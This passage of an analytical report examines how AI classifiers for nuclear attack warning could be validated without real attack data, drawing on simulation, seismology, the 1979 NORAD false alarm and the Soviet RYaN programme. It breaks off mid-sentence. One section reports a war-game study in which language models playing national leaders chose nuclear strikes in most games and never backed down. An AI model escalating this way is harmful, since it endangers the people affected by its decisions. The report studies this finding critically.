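Developers of driverless cars use simulation to test crashes and rare hazards. They build the scenes in two main ways, the more conservative of which is to reconstruct real events. In 2021 the developer Waymo published simulations of 72 fatal crashes involving human drivers around Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

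Such a reconstruction starts from police records and physical evidence. But once the software brakes or swerves, the simulation departs from what happened, and the developers have to assume how everybody else would have reacted. Simulators that rebuild scenes from recordings have a similar limit. NVIDIA (2026) describes them as photorealistic but tied to the data originally captured, so they struggle with new situations.

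The newer method uses a generative world model, which simulates what the car's sensors would detect as the car moves. Waymo (2026) introduced one in February, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Engineers can ask in plain language for snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado or an elephant in the road, and the model generates camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos, so the model can simulate things that Waymo's own cars have never encountered.

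Waymo calls the results hyper-realistic and shows many examples, but its announcement contains no measurement of realism. The lidar data need the most checking, because the model learned about elephants and tornadoes from ordinary video, which contains no lidar, and then had to transfer that knowledge to Waymo's sensors. Waymo says that converting real dashcam footage gives the highest degree of realism, because those simulations, unlike scenes made from a text prompt, start from something that happened.

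Waymo could check the model on common scenes by giving it only the camera images from recorded drives and comparing the lidar data it generates with the real lidar recordings. It could then repeat this with types of object left out of the model's training on Waymo's data, much like the test on held-out missile types, to see how quickly accuracy declines. It could not check its most unusual scenes this way.

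Driving on real roads tests Waymo's whole system. Its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, which is strong evidence about common situations but much weaker evidence about rare ones such as tornadoes. Adversaries matter little here because few people try to make driverless cars crash, and tornadoes do not adapt to the cars' software. The gap in the evidence is therefore mostly due to rarity, and more driving will slowly reduce it.

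### Underground nuclear tests

Of the four fields, only seismic monitoring has to recognise a nuclear explosion. An underground explosion pushes outwards in all directions and produces mainly compression waves, or P waves. An earthquake occurs when rock slips along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves, or S waves. A high ratio of P to S waves is therefore a sign of an explosion.

Unlike missile warning, seismology has real positive examples. States have carried out roughly 1,500 underground nuclear tests, but few are recent. The recent ones include six by North Korea between October 2006 and September 2017. Modern seismometers recorded all six, at magnitudes from a little over 4 to a little over 6, and seismologists identified them as explosions. Taken alone, six successes out of six would allow a miss rate of up to 39 per cent, by the formula used earlier for attacks. The six cases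 are also not independent, because all the explosions were at one test site. Confidence in the method comes mostly from the older tests and from the physics.

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, showed that a rule based on older tests can be less reliable at a new site. To distinguish explosions from earthquakes, seismologists had long compared the strength of waves that travel through the Earth with the strength of those that travel along its surface, because explosions usually produce weak surface waves for their size. The 2006 test produced unusually strong surface waves and fell close to the line between explosions and earthquakes. The ratio of P to S waves identified it more clearly as an explosion. Seismologists later proposed moving the line, which they could do because they had a recording of the test.

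Machine-learning classifiers have mostly been trained on earthquakes and industrial blasts, which are far more common than nuclear tests. Neural networks trained on five years of recordings from Utah matched the analysts' labels for more than 98 per cent of events, and most of the disagreements turned out to be the analysts' mistakes. In *Exploration of Machine Learning Methods to Seismic Event Discrimination*, Kharita, Denolle and colleagues (2025) separate earthquakes, explosions, surface events and noise in the Pacific Northwest, a harder task than the two-class problem in most earlier work. None of the explosions in either region's training data was a nuclear test, so good scores there show that a classifier can recognise local blasting, not nuclear tests.

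Performance in a new region is more relevant to monitoring. *Combining Deep Learning with Physics Based Features in Explosion-Earthquake Discrimination* (2022) describes a classifier that uses both raw recordings and physical measurements, such as the ratio of P to S waves. It performed better in new regions than models that used deep learning alone. This result is relevant to warning classifiers because a network given only recordings can learn peculiarities of a region or test range. Measurements with a known physical cause are more likely to remain reliable elsewhere, at least for recognising a launch.

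Even when the training data include nuclear tests, a classifier's overall score depends on how the other classes are defined. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025) compares seven methods on seven classes, including nuclear explosions and "felt", "damaging" and "generic" earthquakes. Whether people felt an earthquake depends partly on where they live, so a classifier cannot always determine that from the waves. Confusion between the earthquake classes would lower the overall score without affecting how well the classifier recognised nuclear tests. An assessor should therefore ask for the miss rate on the nuclear class separately.

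Seismologists can also stage a close substitute for a nuclear test. In 1993 the United States set off more than 1,000 tons of chemical explosive in a tunnel at its Nevada test site and compared the signals with those of nuclear tests nearby. The two kinds of explosion produce very similar waves, so each new chemical explosion helps check the models. Test launches serve a similar purpose in missile warning, but only for detecting and identifying missiles.

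A state that wants to hide a nuclear test could explode the device in a large cavity, which muffles the seismic waves, or time the test to coincide with an earthquake or a mine blast. The United States measured the effect of a cavity in 1966, when it exploded a small nuclear device in one left in Mississippi salt by an earlier test. The signal was about 70 times weaker than the same explosion would have produced in solid salt. Few such experiments exist, and the six North Korean tests add little evidence about concealment. North Korea announced them all, so they show how well seismologists recognise tests that a state is willing to reveal.

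### Which precedent comes closest

| Field | Measurements behind the parts | Real cases behind the whole | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 411,867 recorded encounters | 279 staged encounters at safe distances, a nine-month trial and decades of TCAS use | None |
| Missile defence | Flight tests, with gaps for debris and Patriot | Regional attacks of limited size; no attack on the United States | Yes, and ahead of the models |
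| Driverless cars | Recorded drives and crashes; Waymo gives no measure of realism for generated scenes | Nearly 200 million miles, with few or no examples of the rarest scenes | Rarely |
| Seismic monitoring | Chemical explosions and recorded earthquakes | About 1,500 underground nuclear tests | Yes, with a few experiments on concealment |
| Nuclear attack warning | Test launches and theatre missile attacks | None | Yes |

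Seismic monitoring, like attack assessment, has to pick out a rare nuclear event that someone may want to hide. A seismic classifier has to recognise a physical process, which is the same regardless of who sets off the explosion or why, so seismic monitoring is a good guide to detecting launches or nuclear detonations. Attack assessment also depends on what the launches mean, which can't be determined from a wave or plume.

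Missile defence is a closer comparison because it deals with the same missiles and uses some of the same sensors, including the SBIRS satellites and the early warning radars. It also faces opponents who adapt, and its records don't contain a large attack on the United States either.

Missile defence differs from nuclear attack classification in two ways. Its engineers have had real attacks to learn from, though only regional and conventional ones, and have used them to correct their software. The decision is also different. A defence system can engage any missile heading for something it protects, without determining whether the warhead is nuclear or what the attacker intends. Engaging a harmless object usually just wastes an interceptor, whereas a classifier that mistakes a harmless event for a nuclear attack could contribute to starting a nuclear war.

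Missile defence has not successfully validated its simulations either. DOT&E still does not consider them adequate for judging the whole system, even after decades of flight tests and several real attacks. The builders of an attack classifier would have less evidence and would need it to support a more serious decision.

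## Using exercises, war games and expert judgement as data

Nuclear commands have rehearsed attacks for decades, so they have plenty of records of simulated ones. In an exercise, software turns a scenario into messages like those that satellites and radars would send. Crews respond, and the system logs what they did and when. Each event has a reliable label because the planners decided in advance which launches were attacks.

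The scripted messages are the least useful part of an exercise for training a classifier. An exercise only has to drive the displays, so a message may give a missile's launch point, time and heading without any simulated infrared data behind it. A model that takes raw sensor data as input could learn nothing from such a message, and one that takes processed tracks could learn only the planners' idea of an attack.

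Exercise data tends to be repetitive. Planners script nuclear exercises months ahead, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and the scenarios usually follow the same course. Political friction raises the alert level, extra staff join the crews, the crisis worsens, and airborne command posts take off to await the nuclear exchange. In data from 100 such exercises, a raised alert level would precede every attack. A classifier that used the alert level as a clue would do well on further exercises but could miss an attack that came without a build-up.

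The crews' responses are more valuable because they are measurements of real people. Suppose 40 crews each handle ten scripted events with a classifier's verdict on the screen, and the organisers make the verdict wrong in half of them. If the crews accept 60 of the 200 wrong verdicts but make only 16 errors on 200 similar events without the classifier, they are relying on it too much. The same runs would show whether the display is clear and how long a decision takes. An aid can slow decisions as well as speed them up. In a 2024 game about a Taiwan crisis, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations.

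These measurements are limited because crews usually know they are in an exercise. Some training uses no-notice launches, but many crew members do not believe a surprise attack will happen and treat the drills as an obligation, according to War on the Rocks. In a real attack they would first ask whether the data were genuine, so their exercise times are probably too short. The article recommends that a "red team", a group playing the enemy, launch simulated nuclear and cyber attacks that give crews little time to prepare. This would improve the data on how crews behave, but the attacks would still be invented.

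### The NORAD alarm of 9 November 1979

Realistic exercise data are also dangerous if they reach the live system. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts that shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD's command post in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, and at two Pentagon command centres showed a massive Soviet missile attack. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system with simulated attack data, which had appeared on the regular warning displays.

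In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) forwarded the explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's operators could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels. The third, a missile attack conference, would have included the president.

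Doubts arose within a minute. The Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the warning satellites showed no matching launches and the radars had detected nothing, although both systems were working. Brown wrote that the conference judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data lasted three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. The six- and eight-minute figures may refer to different steps.

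By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, and concluded that people and independent sensors had contained the error. As defence secretary, Brown was judging his own department, but the basic facts support his conclusion.

Some popular details of the story are doubtful:

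- Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an Air Force article, reports that command centres notified the president, that the United States began preparing its nuclear forces and that the Soviet Union responded likewise. Brown's memo contradicts the claim about American forces. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, did complain to Carter on 14 November, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) finds it unclear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert or Moscow had only read about it in the press.
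- In a well-known account by the former CIA director Robert Gates, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned of the attack in a phone call at three in the morning. The time does not fit. It fits another false alarm better, that of 3 June 1980, which began at about 2.26 a.m. in Washington. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, wrote that he had listened to that night's conference call, according to another posting by the National Security Archive.
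- Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's own investigators spent four months on the problem and could not reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

The third point matters most for anyone designing safeguards, because a rule against loading the wrong tape might not have prevented the alarm.

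### Keeping simulated and live data apart

NORAD first tried stricter procedures, but simulated data got through twice more in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March 1980, during tests of a new radar that was not yet in service, a computer matched a simulated target to a real one and sent the result to NORAD. On 6 March, test data from a satellite test went out as real because a switch at the ground station in Australia was in the wrong position. The organisers had notified everyone 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights and opened a voice line between the participants. Because of these precautions, everyone concerned recognised the mistake at once and no forces reacted.

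The more lasting remedy was a $16 million test centre with equivalent computers, which NORAD built away from Cheyenne Mountain. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concludes that this type of false alert should not recur, because testing no longer takes place on the live system.

The false alarm of June 1980 showed that the format of test messages matters too. NORAD continuously sent messages to other command posts to check the lines. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD then removed the missile count from the format of the line checks.

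A specialist unit now sets up about 150 test and exercise configurations a year. Smith reports no incidents in any test or exercise the unit has overseen since 1980, but the claim comes from the unit's own service, and the same article's account of 1979 is unreliable.

Under Strategic Instruction 534-16, the 2011 warning procedures, theatre warning crews start their spoken launch reports with "exercise, exercise, exercise" when required. Hayes quotes this as part of the format for voice reports, so dataset builders should not assume that the matching electronic message has a similar mark. A dataset of only the electronic messages may lose the one sign that an event was part of an exercise.

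The peacetime rule of two-action release, which can mean pressing a button twice, guards against a slip of the hand. Hayes points out that this is not the two-person rule, under which a second person has to agree. Two-action release would not have helped in 1979, when the operators believed what the display showed. If a false report goes out, crews must cancel it, and if a fault keeps producing false reports, they can disable the system that sends them.

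The equivalent precaution for a dataset is to record each event's origin when it enters the archive and to store exercise data separately. EASA's traceability requirement already supports this practice. The builders should keep the origin field out of the model's inputs, or the model will learn to recognise exercises instead of attacks.

A classifier trained on simulated attacks would have been particularly dangerous in November 1979. If it had taken its data from NORAD's processed messages, it would have received a simulated attack of the kind it was trained to recognise, and would probably have reported an attack with high confidence. The officers rejected the warning because data that had reached them by another route did not show an attack. An assessor should therefore find out where in the warning chain a classifier gets its data, and whether its users can check its output against sensor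 data that does not pass through the same computers.

### RYaN and its computer model

The Soviet Union went further and tried to build a warning system from expert judgement. In May 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, announced an intelligence programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It was meant to detect Western preparations for a surprise nuclear strike.

Much of the detail comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes a catalogue of 292 political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic indicators. These indicators included changes in military communications, large exercises and activity in the White House car park. The Stasi reported that it could cover 226 of them, to varying degrees. The KGB created 300 posts for the work, and the monthly summaries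 continued until April 1989, long after relations with the West had improved.

The way officers collected the data was seriously flawed. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers abroad had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. Large exercises caused a second problem, because some of the listed indicators would appear in both a realistic rehearsal and preparations for war. Several would have occurred during Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons. In August 1984 a KGB deputy director told the Stasi that the indicators needed to be more precise, and worried about being deceived by them.

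The computer model was a separate part of the programme, and less is known about it. PFIAB, the board that advises American presidents on intelligence, described it in a secret report in 1990. A special KGB unit ran the model to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of strength between the two sides. It was supposed to warn when the Soviet Union had become so weak by comparison that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's figure of more than 40,000 weighted elements, which were military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the war with Nazi Germany.

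The program produced a single number, Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Its designers reportedly considered 60 safe and 40 critical, and the score in 1984 was reportedly about 45. The program therefore measured Soviet weakness rather than estimating the chance of an attack from signs of one. Its designers assumed, with 1941 in mind, that weakness would invite an attack.

An invented example shows how much such a score depends on the experts. Suppose they rate Soviet strength at 60 per cent of the American level in military terms, 30 in economic terms and 40 in political terms. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 47. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the same ratings give 39, which is below the critical line of 40. Nobody could test which weights were right, or whether 40 was the correct line, because no nuclear attack had followed any score.

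The model's influence is also uncertain. The American board thought Soviet leaders were highly dependent on it during the war scare of the early 1980s. Schaefer and colleagues call the computer system primitive, and quote the Stasi's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, doubting that the Soviets would carry out their plans for computers. The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet documents that support Gordievsky's account of the intelligence effort, but notes that there are few primary sources from the Soviet side. The monthly summaries in the Stasi collection start in August 1986, so they do not show what RYaN reported during Able Archer 83. Nobody can evaluate the model as a classifier without the program, its weights or a series of its scores.

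### What an expert's label records

Builders could ask today's experts to label invented scenarios as attack or non-attack. Because the scenarios never happened, the labels can only reflect what the experts believe about such events.

Expert labels can change without any new attack data. According to PFIAB, Soviet doctrine until the late 1970s generally assumed that nuclear war would develop in stages, from a political crisis through conventional war to a nuclear exchange. By 1981 the KGB was searching for signs of a surprise strike. A Soviet officer shown a scenario in which a few missiles appear during a quiet week might have labelled it a sensor fault in 1975 and an attack in 1983, although no nuclear attack had occurred in between to justify the change.

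Agreement between experts does not make up for the absence of real attack data. If ten officers give the same label to 95 per cent of 500 scenarios, the labelling rules are clear and the labels are consistent. But the officers may agree because they attended the same courses and took part in the same exercises.

Expert labels are still useful if the builders treat them as opinions. PFIAB recommended that, on questions of grave importance, analysts should set out each major interpretation with a rough probability and the risk of wrongly rejecting it. A labelling scheme could similarly keep every expert's probability and reasons. If six experts put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent and four put it at 10 per cent, the average is 58 per cent, which reflects none of their views. The split is more informative because it shows that a classifier should not be confident about that scenario.

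Experts can also reliably rule things out. An engineer who says that a missile could not have flown a certain path can check that claim against test flights. No comparable check exists for the claim that an enemy would never start with a single missile.

### Language models as players and scriptwriters

Language models can now play both sides of a crisis and write thousands of scenarios cheaply. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study from King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, two at a time, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, the models announced what they intended to do, then chose an action from a ladder running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. Some scenarios were open-ended and others had a deadline.

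Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that Claude started tactical (limited) nuclear strikes in 86 per cent of its games and made strategic nuclear threats in 64 per cent, but never began an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 started tactical strikes in 79 per cent and went to all-out war in 14 per cent. Strategic nuclear threats occurred in 76 per cent of all games. No model chose accommodation or surrender, and nuclear threats seldom made the other side comply. The article describes its headline figure of 95 per cent inconsistently, first as the share of scenarios with nuclear strikes and later as the share with "nuclear signalling".

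The percentages are consistent with a total of 21 games and only 14 per model, so one game would change a model's rate by about seven percentage points. Claude had no all-out wars in its 14 games, but by the formula used earlier for missed attacks, its true rate could be as high as 19 per cent. Its record is weak evidence that it is more restrained than GPT-5.2, which went to all-out war twice.

For someone building a dataset, the effect of the deadline matters more than the ranking. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, so a builder who generated 10,000 crises with it could get mostly restrained or mostly reckless leaders by changing a sentence in the prompt. The rates also cannot serve as a base rate for real crises, because nuclear-armed states have been through several since 1945 and none has ended in a nuclear strike.

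These games produce text and decisions, so they could supply only the scenario for an attack simulation, which is the one part engineers cannot check against test launches. The models learned about nuclear crises from human writing, including strategic theory, histories and thrillers, so an attack they generate is likely to repeat ideas that experts already hold. Nobody can ask those experts where the ideas came from.

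Generated scenarios could also distort planners' expectations. Planners who read hundreds of vivid accounts of escalation may come to see an unlikely path to war as normal. Scenarios also give the enemy a clear motive, so planners may read an ambiguous move as hostile when real intelligence would leave its intent unclear. If they then raise their own readiness, the other side may respond, which will seem to confirm the scenario. RYaN had a similar loop without any language model. Nobody has yet measured this effect in a nuclear command.

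Some scholars, however, think AI could help leaders see a crisis from the opponent's point of view and find ways to back down. A language model might also make scripted exercises less repetitive by proposing openings that planners had not considered. After engineers had removed the physically impossible scenarios, the builders could use the rest to look for failures, as long as they did not treat how often a scenario appeared as a measure of its likelihood.

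### People train without real attacks too

Defenders of exercise data can fairly object that every warning officer now on duty trained without seeing a nuclear attack. Commands accept officers who have passed exercises, so demanding more of a classifier may seem inconsistent.

Like the archive, the officers' experience includes no real nuclear attack. In 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater, warning staff held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. None of the threats was an attack. Over years of such work, staff learn to recognise benign events, but they may also learn to expect a benign event each time. Because the crews have never faced a nuclear attack, the statistical method used for classifiers puts the upper limit on their miss rate for such attacks at 100 per cent.

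The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor is one real case of trained people facing a surprise attack. On the morning of 7 December 1941, before the attack began, two American radar operators in Hawaii detected more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment, found no fault and reported the contact. The radar and its operators had worked correctly, but headquarters misjudged the report and told them the aircraft were friendly bombers, according to War on the Rocks.

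The comparison shows that people bring knowledge to an exercise that a classifier trained only on its records would lack, though it does not show that people are reliable. The officers of 1979 knew that a real attack should appear on the satellites and radars as well as on NORAD's display, and they telephoned other command posts to compare. They did not need training on that particular failure to do this. But unexpected events can confuse people too. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after staff had identified the false data in June 1980, and asked whether crews could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

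A different exercise could address that question better than the usual scripted build-up. Organisers could give some crews a classifier and others none, start with faulty data, and introduce a simulated attack while the crews are still looking for the fault. They could compare how many crews noticed the attack, how long they took, and how often the classifier's output changed their minds. Repeating the exercise with a false attack after the same faulty data would show whether the classifier had made crews better at telling the two apart or only more likely to report an attack.

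## Choosing what a classifier may be used for without attack data

An assessor can approve a model for one use and refuse it for another, so a lack of attack data need not rule out the model entirely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a February 2026 meeting of more than 60 specialists, similarly recommends specifying the system, its function and the role left to people before judging the risk. The assessor has six main options, most of which can be combined.

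### Limiting the model to tasks with real data

Detecting single launches and identifying the type of missile are the easiest uses to justify, because recordings exist for both. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) lists six conditions that make a use of AI in a nuclear force less risky. The table applies these conditions to the two tasks and to attack assessment.

| Lin's condition | Detecting and typing one launch | Assessing an attack |
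|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Often, if a person and a second sensor check the result | No |
| Companies are developing something similar | Partly, since civilian satellites detect fires | No |
| People have time to review the output | A few minutes | A few minutes, with far more at stake |
| A clear ground truth exists | Yes, usually soon after the launch | Not before the warheads arrive |
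| The rest of the system works without the model | Yes | Only if crews keep practising without it |
| Something can limit the harm from a failure | A second type of sensor | Independent sensors, if crews see their data directly |

Lin warns against adding the conditions up into a score, since they have no common scale. He also considers AI poorly suited to judging intent, because there is no clear ground truth to check its judgements against.

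For a narrow approval, the builders need results on launches from test campaigns that were not in the training set, reported separately for each missile type and region. New missiles are the most likely cause of failure. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu et al., 2023) warns that a model overtrained on known Russian and Chinese missiles might misclassify a new North Korean one. The model should therefore be able to answer "unknown type". The builders can test this by leaving one type out of training and counting how often the model confidently labels it as another type. In operation, analysts will usually find such errors when they compare the model's answer with later radar and intelligence data.

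A correct answer can also be misused, since a crew under pressure might treat the identification of an intercontinental missile as a warning of war. The Federation of American Scientists proposes "firebreaks", meaning that a tool approved for support work needs a new review, new tests and a new authorisation before it takes on a more sensitive function. The Defense Innovation Unit's planned alert software illustrates the need for them. According to Peck, the software must have machine-to-machine connections that can drive automated command-and-control workflows, so changing its function might require little more than new settings.

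### Training on benign events and flagging anomalies

An anomaly detector does not need attack examples for training. It learns what benign events look like and flags anything that differs too much from them.

Suppose one type of missile burns for 180 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and has an average peak brightness of 50 units, with a standard deviation of 5. A new launch burns for 210 seconds and reaches 60 units, which is three standard deviations above average for burn time and two for brightness. Squaring these and adding them gives a score of 13. If the two measurements are independent and normally distributed, only 1 per cent of benign launches will score above 9.2. A detector with a threshold of 9.2 would flag this launch.

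For recordings with thousands of values, builders often use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then reconstructs the event from them. The network becomes good at reconstructing the kinds of event in its training data, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an event is unlike those.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think such methods could help intelligence services search large amounts of data for unusual military activity. But they argue that, when used to look for signs of a pre-emptive nuclear attack, machine learning could at best show that some behaviour was abnormal.

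An anomaly detector's score shows only how unusual the data would be for a benign event, and its builders cannot turn that score into a probability of attack without recordings of attacks. A good detector would probably have flagged the moon echoes of 1960, the sunlight on cloud in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket of 1995, although none was an attack. But it could give a very low score to a single nuclear-armed missile of a familiar type, fired from a familiar place.

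The detector will also produce many flags. At the example's threshold, 6,000 benign launches a year would produce about 60, and a war could produce far more. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, assume that nuclear use is most likely to arise from a major conventional war. In such a war, much of the sensor data would be unlike the detector's training data, so the number of flags would peak when crews had the least time to examine them.

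The builders should leave whole categories of events, such as research rockets or large salvoes, out of training and measure how many of those events the detector flags. They should also report how many flags it raises per month on recent data. Crews would quickly notice too many flags, but they would not find out that the detector treats some attacks as normal until such an attack happened.

The wording on the screen matters too. In 1983 the Soviet system showed Stanislav Petrov the words "launch" and "missile strike", although its sensors had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues argue that reporting the flash itself would have reduced the risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. The operator would then have to take an extra step to interpret the data. An anomaly detector should similarly report, for example, that a rocket burned for 30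 seconds longer than usual, without using the word "attack".

### Leaving attack assessment to physics-based rules and people

Some rules do not need attack examples because they follow from physics. Once its motor burns out, a ballistic missile coasts under gravity, so its position and velocity largely determine where it will land. On a 10,000 km flight, a 1 metre per second error in measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about 6 km. Engineers can check such predictions on every test launch with a known impact point, and the calculation is the same whoever fired the missile.

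A system using rules of this kind could report that radars are tracking 40 objects, that 38 of them will land in North America, and that satellites detected 40 matching launches. The responsible commander would then decide whether this was an attack, using information the sensors do not supply, such as the launch schedule and the political situation.

Physics-based rules could be tested by measuring their prediction errors on past launches and by running exercises in which some of the data are false or missing. These rules fail when their designers leave something out, as in 1960, when an early-warning radar system mistook the moon for a missile attack, or when a glide vehicle manoeuvres instead of coasting. But engineers can usually trace a wrong result to the step that caused it, which is much harder with a neural network.

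People also make mistakes when they have the final say. Horowitz and colleagues describe how American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft at the start of the 2003 Iraq war. The operators decided whether to fire, but they relied on incorrect signals from their automated radar systems. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

The best argument for keeping people in charge of the assessment is that they can question the data. Lin believes that an AI combining all the early-warning data in November 1979 would "almost certainly" have mistaken the test data for a real attack, because realistic test data contain everything the sensors would report during a real attack. That seems right for a model that received only NORAD's processed data. A model that also received the sensor data sent directly to other command posts might have detected that the two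 conflicted, if its builders had prepared it for conflicting data.

### Running the model in parallel

In parallel operation, the model classifies live data, and software stores its verdicts without showing them to the duty crew. Analysts later compare the verdicts with what happened. This is better evidence than a test on archived data, because the events come from current sensors, occur in their real proportions, and cannot have been used to train the model.

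Showing a low false alarm rate still takes a long time. Five years without a false alarm would give an upper limit of 0.6 false alarms a year. Retraining the model restarts the count, so a model retrained every year would never get below a limit of three a year. Parallel operation also provides no evidence about missed attacks unless an attack happens.

The most useful result is a comparison with the existing process. In 1979, for example, American warning staff evaluated 78 possible threats. Analysts could have run a model alongside the staff and checked how many of the 78 it dismissed, how quickly, and whether it raised alarms about other events that had not concerned the staff.

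Falcone and colleagues warn that because attacks are so infrequent, a system will keep correctly reporting "no attack", which will convince operators that it is more accurate than it is.

An officer who knows about the model might also ask for its verdict during a crisis. Releasing verdicts only after a delay of, say, 30 days would help to prevent this, and access logs would show any breach. Parallel operation also tests the model without its users, but the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to test the whole team of people and AI, which requires exercises as well as parallel operation.

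### Adding a monitor for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks whether each input resembles the data the builders tested the classifier on. It can use the same mathematics as an anomaly detector, but its output is used to judge whether the classifier is reliable for that input.

The first checks compare each input with simple ranges from the operational design domain (ODD), which might cover the sun's angle, the number of objects and whether every sensor is working. Sensor health is worth including because, as Agahi notes, technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. A second check gives each input an anomaly score to catch unusual combinations. If an input fails either check, the system withholds the classifier's verdict and shows the crew the reason. The crew must not mistake a withheld verdict for "no attack" and needs a well-practised procedure that works without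 the classifier.

To evaluate a monitor, the assessor should ask how many of the classifier's errors it catches and how many correct verdicts it withholds. Suppose a classifier makes 40 errors and gives 4,000 correct verdicts on types of launch left out of its training. If the monitor flags 30 of the errors and 200 of the correct verdicts, it catches 75 per cent of the errors and withholds 5 per cent of the correct verdicts. The other ten errors would reach the crew without a warning. In operation, analysts could find such errors by searching the logs. If the monitor is too sensitive, crews will start to ignore it.

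A monitor is well worth adding to a launch detector. It helps an attack classifier much less because, like the discriminator, it would either reject a large nuclear salvo as unfamiliar or accept it based only on simulated attacks.

### Refusing the model

Refusing a use makes sense when it depends on recognising attacks and the users do not want a narrower one. The draft aviation standard ED-324 would probably exclude such a use anyway, because it stops at level C. The assessor can refuse without proving that the model would fail, because the builders must show that it works.

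Refusing a model can also do harm, because the existing system stays in place with all its faults. McDonnell and colleagues list more decision time for leaders among the ways AI could reduce nuclear risk. To find out whether a refused model would have resolved false alarms sooner, the assessor can keep a copy and run it on each year's recorded events. If it repeatedly resolves them faster than the crews, the builders have a case for a limited approval.

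States will also differ in which error they fear more. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American officials worry more about false alarms, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a surprise attack. A state that mainly fears a missed attack may be more tempted to accept a classifier, but its rate of missed attacks is the error rate its builders cannot measure.

### A model that scores 99.9 per cent on simulated attacks

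In 2023 Saltini opened a call for a moratorium with a fictional war over Taiwan in 2029. The United States relies on a deep learning model that was trained on synthetic data and has a perfect record of detecting test launches. The model reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles that does not exist. There is no time for further checks, and the United States decides to launch a counterattack. The perfect record was misleading because it showed that the model detected real launches, but not how often it would report launches that had not happened.

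Suppose an assessor faces a similar case, in which the builders of an attack classifier want to show its classifications to the crew that assesses attacks. They report that it recognised 9,990 of 10,000 simulated attacks (99.9 per cent) and made no errors on 600 recorded test launches.

The assessor first asks what "clean" means. The builders explain that the model never classified a test launch as an attack, so the record measures only false alarms. With no errors in 600 launches, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 0.5 per cent. At 6,000 launches a year, that would allow up to 30 false alarms a year. The 600 launches came from only 60 test campaigns, and if the launches within each campaign were nearly identical, the limit would be 5 per cent, or 300 false alarms a year.

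Next, the assessor looks at the ten missed attacks. The builders generated the 10,000 simulations from 20 scripts, with 500 variations of each. All ten misses came from the script in which the attacker disables a radar first. The miss rate for that script is 2 per cent, 20 times the average, and an enemy could choose to attack that way.

The assessor then runs two more tests. In the first, the model classifies three of 600 simulated test launches as attacks. This is in its favour, because a model that had only learned to recognise simulated data would have made far more errors. The second test uses 12 recorded salvoes of conventional missiles that were not in the training set, and the model classifies two of them as nuclear attacks. With so few salvoes, the true error rate could be as high as 44 per cent. The test launches had not revealed this problem because nearly all of them involved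 a single missile.

The written finding might read:

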